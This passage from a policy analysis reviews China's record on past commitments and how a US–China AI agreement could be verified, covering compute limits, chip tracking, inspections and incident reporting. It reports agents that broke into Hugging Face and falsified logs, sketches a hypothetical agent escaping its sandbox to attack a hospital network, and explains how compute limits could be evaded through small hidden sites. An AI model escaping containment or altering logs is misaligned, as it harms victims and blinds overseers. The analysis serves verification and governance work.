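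A team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol narrowed down the source in 2019, also in *Nature*. When frequent air samples from stations on Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan showed spikes of CFC-11, the team used weather models to work out where the air had come from. They found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000. The increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found 18 Chinese companies that admitted to using the gas, which made good foam and was cheaper than the legal substitutes.

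The Chinese environment ministry sent inspectors to foam makers, destroyed illegal production sites and promised better monitoring. Two further studies, published in *Nature* in 2021, measured the result. Global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level by 2019. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes that year, about 10,000 tonnes below the average for 2014–2017. Foam made with the illegal gas may still hold up to 112,000 tonnes of it, which will leak out slowly.

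Park and colleagues also found that related chemicals declined one to two years before CFC-11 did, which suggests that production was already falling in 2017 and 2018. Some of the improvement may therefore have begun before the first *Nature* paper. Broader environmental inspections at the time probably closed some illegal producers too.

This is the clearest case of local evasion. Nothing suggests that national leaders wanted the gas produced, and small factories could hide from the central government as well as from foreigners. Local officials in the same two provinces had protected polluting industries before. During the national campaign against smog that began in 2013, some of these officials under-reported emissions or disabled monitors, until the central government sent inspection teams that bypassed them.

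### Military hotlines that went unanswered

In 2008 China and the United States agreed to set up a direct telephone line between their defence ministries. The equipment worked, but Chinese officials have often declined to use it in a crisis. Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, complained in 2021 that the few times Americans had tried such lines, the phone had rung for hours in an empty room.

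In August 2022, Beijing cancelled several regular military talks with the United States to protest against House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, shortly after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak with his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry refused, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere. Beijing restored the regular talks only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

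Calls between the two militaries have sometimes gone through. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the top American officer, reached his Chinese counterpart by phone to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. American officials had arranged both calls, and the Chinese general could take them without conceding anything.

The refusals were political choices. Beijing treats contact between the two militaries as dependent on good relations, while Washington wants it most when relations are bad. Many analysts also think Chinese leaders don't want to make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near China's coast. Chinese officers also have little freedom to speak before the Party leadership has settled on a position. China did not clearly break the 2008 agreement by not answering, because agreeing to set up a phone line does not oblige either side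 to answer calls.

### Nuclear and missile undertakings

China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 as one of the five states the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. It does not have to accept inspections of its nuclear facilities, but it offers the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of civilian sites from which inspectors may choose. In 2002 it became the first of the five to bring into force an additional agreement on reporting, although its version is much narrower than the one that states without nuclear weapons accept. China has also hosted regular international inspections of declared chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It can therefore accept foreign inspectors at sites it has agreed to open.

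Its record on exports is more mixed.

| Undertaking | What followed |
|---|---|
| 1996: no help to nuclear facilities outside IAEA inspection | Made after a Chinese state company sold parts for uranium centrifuges to Pakistan. China kept building reactors there under inspection |
| 1997: no new nuclear cooperation with Iran | Largely kept. In return, Washington allowed American companies to sell nuclear technology to China |
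| 2000: no help to other countries in developing nuclear-capable ballistic missiles | China published export controls in 2002, but Washington went on sanctioning Chinese suppliers of missile programmes in Iran and Pakistan |
| 2004: rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group | China built more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an earlier agreement covered them. Other members disputed this |

The Iran promise is the best example of China keeping a promise that required a sacrifice, because it meant giving up a customer. US intelligence services could watch for large projects, and the American side of the bargain depended on China's conduct. The missile promise was harder to keep because small private traders could ship metals and electronics with civilian uses. Beijing may not have known about every sale, but American officials publicly named the trader Li Fangwei for years and China never announced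 prosecuting him, so Chinese tolerance explains at least part of that failure.

China has also stopped voluntarily reporting its civilian plutonium stocks. From the late 1990s, it and eight other countries reported their stocks to the IAEA each year. China's last report covered the end of 2016, and it gave no public explanation for stopping. In July 2024, it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

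Disputes over nuclear testing can persist even with a worldwide detection network. In 1996 China signed the treaty banning nuclear tests, and it has announced no test since. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret test in June 2020, which China denied. The organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring stations said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time, though its network may miss very small ones.

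### What the kept promises share

| Case | Result | Main source of the trouble | Could outsiders measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase One purchases | Missed | Outside shocks and unrealistic targets, then the leadership's preferences | Yes |
| Soybeans, 2025–26 | First target met late, second nearly met | Little trouble beyond price | Yes |
| WTO rulings | Mostly carried out, often late | The leadership, in protecting favoured industries and film | Mostly |
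| Commercial hacking | Kept for about two years | The state's own agencies | Partly |
| CFC-11 | Broken, then repaired | Local evasion | Yes |
| Military hotlines | Often unanswered | The leadership | Yes |
| Nuclear help to Iran | Largely kept | Little trouble known | Partly |
| Missile exports | Often broken | Private traders and official tolerance | Partly |

Detection mattered most in the CFC-11 case, where it exposed conduct that Beijing already had reason to stop, and at the WTO, where a finding could lead to a penalty. Detection alone does not explain the results, because everyone could also see that the hotline went unanswered and that China was behind on its Phase One purchases.

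The record better fits the view that China keeps agreements when they align with its domestic aims. Most of the WTO rulings suited economic reform, the fall in hacking suited army reform, and China had no national interest in illegal foam. But observers usually judge Beijing's aims after seeing what it did, which weakens this explanation. The soybean purchases and the Iran promise are exceptions. Both went against a commercial interest, and China was getting something specific from Washington in return for each.

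A central agency with the power to enforce also helped. Two state companies could buy the soybeans, and national inspectors could shut foam factories that local officials had ignored. Central power could work against agreements too, since the same leadership could stop buying crops or leave a telephone unanswered.

Of these factors, central enforcement applies best to AI. China has only a handful of frontier developers, and the Manus case suggests that Beijing can make an AI company obey within months. Local protection could still matter because provinces compete for laboratories and data centres, but a leading laboratory is much harder to overlook than a small foam factory.

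China's interests align only partly with keeping AI commitments. Beijing has its own reasons to guard against AI-enabled attacks and biological misuse, but for a model that would give China the lead, the film case is the more likely guide to its behavior. China's interest in keeping a commitment may also fade, as it did with the hacking pledge once relations worsened.

Outside detection is the feature of these earlier agreements that applies least well to frontier AI. Air sampling in South Korea can detect ozone-depleting gases from China, and customs records can show how many soybeans it imports, but neither method can show whether a Chinese laboratory is training a model or has tested one before release. Until outsiders have another way to check, a promise about what happens inside a Chinese laboratory will be more like the Phase One clauses on technology transfer, which were hard to verify,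 than like the soybean target.

How reliable a promise is also depends on whose conduct it restrains. If Beijing promised to keep companies from releasing a dangerous model, it would be policing others, as it did with the foam makers. A promise to limit military AI or AI-assisted hacking would restrain the army and the security ministries, and the precedents for that are the 2015 hacking pledge and the unanswered hotline. The AI incident channel agreed in September 2026 could also go unanswered, since the most important messages would arrive when relations were at their worst.

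## How an AI agreement could be checked and made to last

Air sampling exposed China's illegal CFC-11. There is no equivalent for most promises about AI, so outsiders could check them only if Beijing gave them access.

| Commitment | What outsiders could see without China's help | What they could check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | How a model behaves, once its weights are public | Test records, and repeat runs of the tests |
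| Notice of serious incidents | Incidents that reach foreign networks | Company logs and reports to the regulator |
| Limits on training computation | Large data centres, but not what runs in them | Numbers of chips and, less reliably, what the chips compute |
| Human control of weapons | Almost nothing | Orders, manuals and exercises, but not the settings used in a war |

The table lists breaches roughly from easiest to hardest to detect. Testing comes first because most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so foreign testers can examine them. If they find a dangerous ability, they know the company's own test was missing, poor or ignored. By then the company can't recall the weights, so Dong wants outside tests before release of whether a model can write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge, or deceive and manipulate people.

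An unreported incident comes to light if a foreign victim notices it, but one that stays inside a laboratory may never come to light. Even the company may learn of it late. VOA reports that the nearly 700 OpenAI-based agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 falsified logs to hide what they had done.

Human control of weapons is the hardest promise to check, because the same drone can fly with or without a person approving its targets. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, discuss how AI could become part of nuclear early warning and decision support. An inspector could confirm that a person gives the final order and still not know how much software had influenced the decision.

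### The MIRI draft agreement

Limits on training computation depend the most on inspection. The treaty text that Scher and colleagues published for MIRI in November 2025 turns their proposed halt into these limits on each training run:

| Training run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors; approved methods only |
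| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Above 10^23, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

These limits are far below current practice. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation as the ban allows, and training the largest Chinese models took about twenty times as much. The threshold in China's export proposal of October 2026 is a hundred times what the ban allows. China could keep running its existing models but would have to stop training new ones of the kind it now plans to license for export.

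The limits work only if inspectors know where the chips are. The draft covers any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about US$500,000 in 2025.

1. Within 120 days, each country finds its clusters, gathers them in declared facilities and submits a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
2. Monitors follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility. A factory that they cannot monitor stops making AI chips.
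3. Anyone moving chips gives 14 days' notice and waits for approval from the treaty's technical body.
4. Inspectors stay on site. They use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match.
5. If they still can't tell what the chips are doing, the operator switches them off.

The draft also provides for challenge inspections, which one party can request when it suspects another of cheating. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would have to approve them. The council needs consensus for any step it initiates, which seems to let either government block an inspection of its own sites. Each government could still use satellites and spies to monitor the other.

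The more unusual limits are on research into better training methods, training spread over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. To enforce them, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits, grouped by whether they look for secret projects, monitor declared organisations, check declared chips or stop the technology from spreading.

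The draft also adds a dispute process for breaches, meant to reduce the need for sanctions or for disrupting a violator's project. Gathering the chips in known places would make them easier to disable, but a government could still leave the treaty and use its own chips. The council could therefore also cap chip production to keep a country from stockpiling before it left.

### Cheaper training, hidden sites and spying

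Better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit on computation by reducing how much is needed for a given result. MIRI estimates that this amount falls to a third each year. At that rate, a result that now takes 10^24 operations would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and 16 H100s can perform that many in about a week. If the amount fell to a sixth each year, the same change would take about two and a half years.

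MIRI proposes restricting research and lowering the limits when necessary. The head of the technical body could lower them immediately for 30 days, but keeping them lower after that would require the council's approval. The proposal is consistent, but it requires monitoring people as well as counting chips. Scher and colleagues suggest offering whistleblowers asylum and money. Beijing, which reportedly already restricts travel by top AI staff, would probably see such offers as a way to poach them.

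The draft also concentrates on training because of the view, in August 2025, that running existing models would not do much to advance superintelligence. Models have since taken on a growing share of AI research, so a treaty written now would probably also have to require monitoring of how laboratories use finished models. MIRI expects this to be harder to monitor than training.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined which part of such a system would fail first as violations required less computation. They compared eight proposals and divided the work into monitoring declared chips, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect monitoring and tracking to become more expensive but remain workable, and finding hidden chips to become intractable.

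Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Under MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, a hidden site would need the following time to reach the banned level of 10^24 operations.

| Hidden cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | How hard to find, according to MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2 years | Very hard |
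| 100 | 4 months | Hard |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |

Real training would take longer because large clusters lose some speed passing data between chips. Even so, training at a site too small for satellites to find reliably could break the ban within weeks.

The world's unlocated chips could fill many such sites. Epoch AI has identified facilities that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. These figures come from public sources and a search for large sites, so intelligence agencies could do better with sales records, building permits and informants.

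If monitors tracked every new chip, a hidden stock could not grow, and it would become less useful as it aged. This would require monitoring the factories that make the chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, but China is building its own supply chain, so Beijing would have to let monitors into its factories too. The longer the two governments waited, the more existing chips they would have to find.

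China and the United States would also each fear that inspectors were spies, because a data centre may hold model weights, customers' data and military secrets. The draft forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices and allows for less physical access at sensitive sites. But reducing access at military sites makes it easier to cheat there.

Researchers have looked for ways to check what chips compute without reading the secrets on them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) outlines a method that uses network taps, devices attached to the cables between servers. The taps record random samples of the data entering and leaving the AI chips. The owner declares what work the chips did, and a verifier reruns part of it and compares the results with the samples.

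The rerun has to happen somewhere both governments trust not to leak. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this "a tall order" and concludes that checking how a data centre is used "appears difficult". In June 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposed a gateway device that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checking and would not need a processor that both sides trust. The design has not been worked out in detail, and it would provide evidence of what the chips did but not of whether the treaty allowed it.

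A cruder method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links inside it but only a slow link to the outside. That link would be fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow for the data that chips exchange during large-scale training. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any data. Better methods of distributed training would make this limit less reliable.

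Scher and colleagues estimate that chip-level controls able to withstand a capable state need two to five more years of development. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the American company Gladstone AI, said the technology to verify a Chinese halt with confidence did not yet exist when Shapira interviewed him for *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. Harris also thinks the US Senate would never ratify a treaty, and expects Trump to deal directly with Xi after an AI disaster.

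In such an emergency, switching chips off would be the easiest measure to verify, because an inspector can see that a declared data centre has no power without learning anything about the models stored there. A short, complete shutdown of known sites is therefore more practical today than a permanent rule about what those sites may compute, although it would not stop computing at hidden sites.

### Oversight without an independent regulator

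*A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, relies on national regulators that are free of political interference and can stop training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies. The CAC is a Party office, so it could come under pressure to accept a weak test or an understated report if the leadership wanted a model to succeed.

A treaty would therefore suit China better if it required things outsiders can check, such as technical competence, complete records and access for inspectors. China's civil nuclear sector already works somewhat like this. The China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration both belong to Party-led ministries, but the IAEA can inspect the civilian sites on China's list without assuming that either is independent.

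The IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide, according to Scher and colleagues, and it advises builders on how to design plants that are easy to inspect. An AI agreement could copy several of these practices. China could list its large civilian data centres and let inspectors choose which to visit. Inspectors could seal idle chips and film them. Designers of new data centres could put AI chips in separate halls, so that inspectors would not have to enter the rest of the building.

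China's record in the nuclear sector is weak evidence that it would admit inspectors to its most valuable AI laboratories. Opening a civilian reactor to inspectors does not restrict China's nuclear arsenal, and an AI agreement on the same pattern might open ordinary cloud data centres but leave out military ones. China also has its own reason to want competent oversight of its reactors, because an accident would harm China first.

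A treaty could make it harder for provinces to protect local AI companies by providing for technical help to the provinces, including trainers, equipment and standard test procedures. This would also let outsiders see how local offices work. Central government teams could then inspect the provinces, as they did to reduce smog.

Companies could evade the rules too. A laboratory might divide its training among several sites, keep each part below the limit, then combine the resulting models. Party committees inside technology companies could help stop this if the leadership made safety part of their job, but they would report to the Party, not to foreign inspectors.

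China still has trouble making the best chips in large numbers, so access to foreign ones could give it a reason to stay in an agreement. Once it can make enough of its own, it would lose less by leaving. A durable agreement would have to keep rewarding China for compliance, for example with a steady supply of chips that contain verification hardware, or with a share in the profits from advanced systems. The United States used nuclear trade to reward China's promise about Iran, but American politics now makes an offer of advanced chips unlikely.

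### An exchange of testing practice

The modest alternative avoids most of these problems because it requires no restraint. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from government agencies in both countries to meet often and compare how they test models and reduce risks. The meetings would first cover the risks that AI could be used for hacking, help someone develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or make errors that damage critical infrastructure. They would not cover chip controls, China's policy of releasing open models or Chinese access to American models.

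Such an exchange suits China's system fairly well. The CAC, the industry ministry and the technical institutes could take part without new powers, and Beijing would not have to admit inspectors. Neither government would have promised to change its conduct, so there would be little to verify, but the exchange could also run smoothly for years while both countries trained more dangerous models.

McGuire would aim for an agreement that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Triolo suggested a crisis mechanism with red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think the United States and China should rebuild some trust before setting red lines. The R Street Institute worries that finance ministries will negotiate binding commitments because these make a summit look productive.

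American and Chinese testers could check each other's work by separately running the same hacking test on a Chinese open-weight model and comparing their scores. Neither side would reveal a secret model. A large difference in scores would show that one side was testing badly or holding something back. Repeating the exchange every few months would give both governments a record of whether the other's tests could be trusted. MIRI's own plan begins with transparency and confidence-building, so such an exchange would not rule out a stricter agreement later.

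### A serious AI incident at a Chinese company

An agreement to notify each other of incidents falls between a loose exchange and a treaty, because it requires each government to take a specific step when something has gone wrong. In China, incident reports could first be made under the domestic cybersecurity incident rules, in force since 1 November 2025, and then passed to the channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026.

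Suppose a company in Hangzhou is testing an agent that escapes its sandbox, breaks into an American hospital group's network and shuts down part of it. The rules classify the company as an ordinary network operator, and its local regulator is the CAC office of Zhejiang province.

| Step | Deadline | Where the notice could stall |
|---|---|---|
| The company discovers the break-in | None | The agent has altered the logs, or staff take it for a minor fault |
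| The company tells the provincial CAC | 4 hours | The damage is abroad, so the company decides that the rules do not apply |
| The provincial CAC tells the national CAC | 1 hour, for incidents graded "major" or worse | The province grades the incident too low or protects the company |
| The national CAC tells the Party leadership | None published | Agencies disagree about the cause or about who is responsible |
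| The leadership approves a message to Washington | None published | Security officials object, or relations are bad |
| Washington receives the message and responds | None published | Nobody is on duty, or the Americans suspect a deliberate attack |

The domestic part could be quick. The CAC's Q&A on the rules gives deadlines of four hours and then one hour, so a major incident should reach the national regulator within five hours of the company discovering it. For critical infrastructure, the limits are one hour and then half an hour. The time probably runs from when the operator becomes aware of the incident, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*. A company that does not yet know the cause can send a preliminary report and add to it later.

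The more serious problem is that the company may not have to report at all. The rules cover events that harm networks or data and have a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. Latham & Watkins read this as harm to China's own public interest, so a break-in at an American hospital might not qualify unless it also damaged a Chinese system or threatened a diplomatic crisis. Lawyers also disagree about how severe an incident must be to trigger the four-hour deadline. Latham & Watkins think even a "general" incident, the lowest grade, is enough, while a legal overview on Mondaq applies the deadline only from the next grade up.

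The grading does not fit the case either, because none of the published thresholds concerns an AI system that escapes human control. An incident counts as major if, for example, it causes direct losses above 20 million yuan, leaks the personal data of more than 10 million citizens or stops critical infrastructure for over an hour. The highest grade also has a threshold for illegal content on government or leading news websites, such as 100,000 reposts on social platforms, according to Mondaq's summary of the criteria. If the province gave the hospital case a grade lower than "major", the one-hour deadline for telling Beijing would not apply.

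In a more specific guide for generative AI from September 2025, TC260 advised providers to report at once if incidents of the more serious grades happened five times in 24 hours, affected more than 10,000 users or might harm society. The overview on Mondaq gives large data leaks and serious violations of "core socialist values" as examples. The guide is not binding, and a single escape that affected no users in China might not meet its first two tests.

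The rules do encourage reporting. Regulators can punish concealment more heavily when it leads to serious harm, and can be lenient with a company that took sensible precautions and reported on time. Individuals can also use a national hotline, 12387, or its website, so an engineer could alert the authorities even if the company or province was reluctant to report.

The published route ends at the national CAC. The CAC could inform Cai Qi while the police or the Ministry of State Security opened its own inquiry. He Lifeng would have to wait for agencies he does not oversee. The leaders would have to decide whether to admit that a Chinese agent was responsible, perhaps before anyone was sure. By then the hospital might have told the American government, which would be waiting for an explanation.

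Beijing could remove several of these obstacles without a treaty. The CAC could add a category for AI incidents covering sandbox escapes and damage to foreign networks. The leadership could authorise the national CAC in advance to send a short first notice giving the time, the systems affected, the internet addresses the agent used and whether it was still active. The notice would reveal nothing about the model's weights. Triolo told VOA that how durable the channel was would depend on how the two governments protected sensitive information, so notices this narrow would also be easier to keep sending.

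Once both governments had staffed the channel, their offices could exchange a test message every month. If a message went unanswered, they would learn of the failure before they needed the channel.
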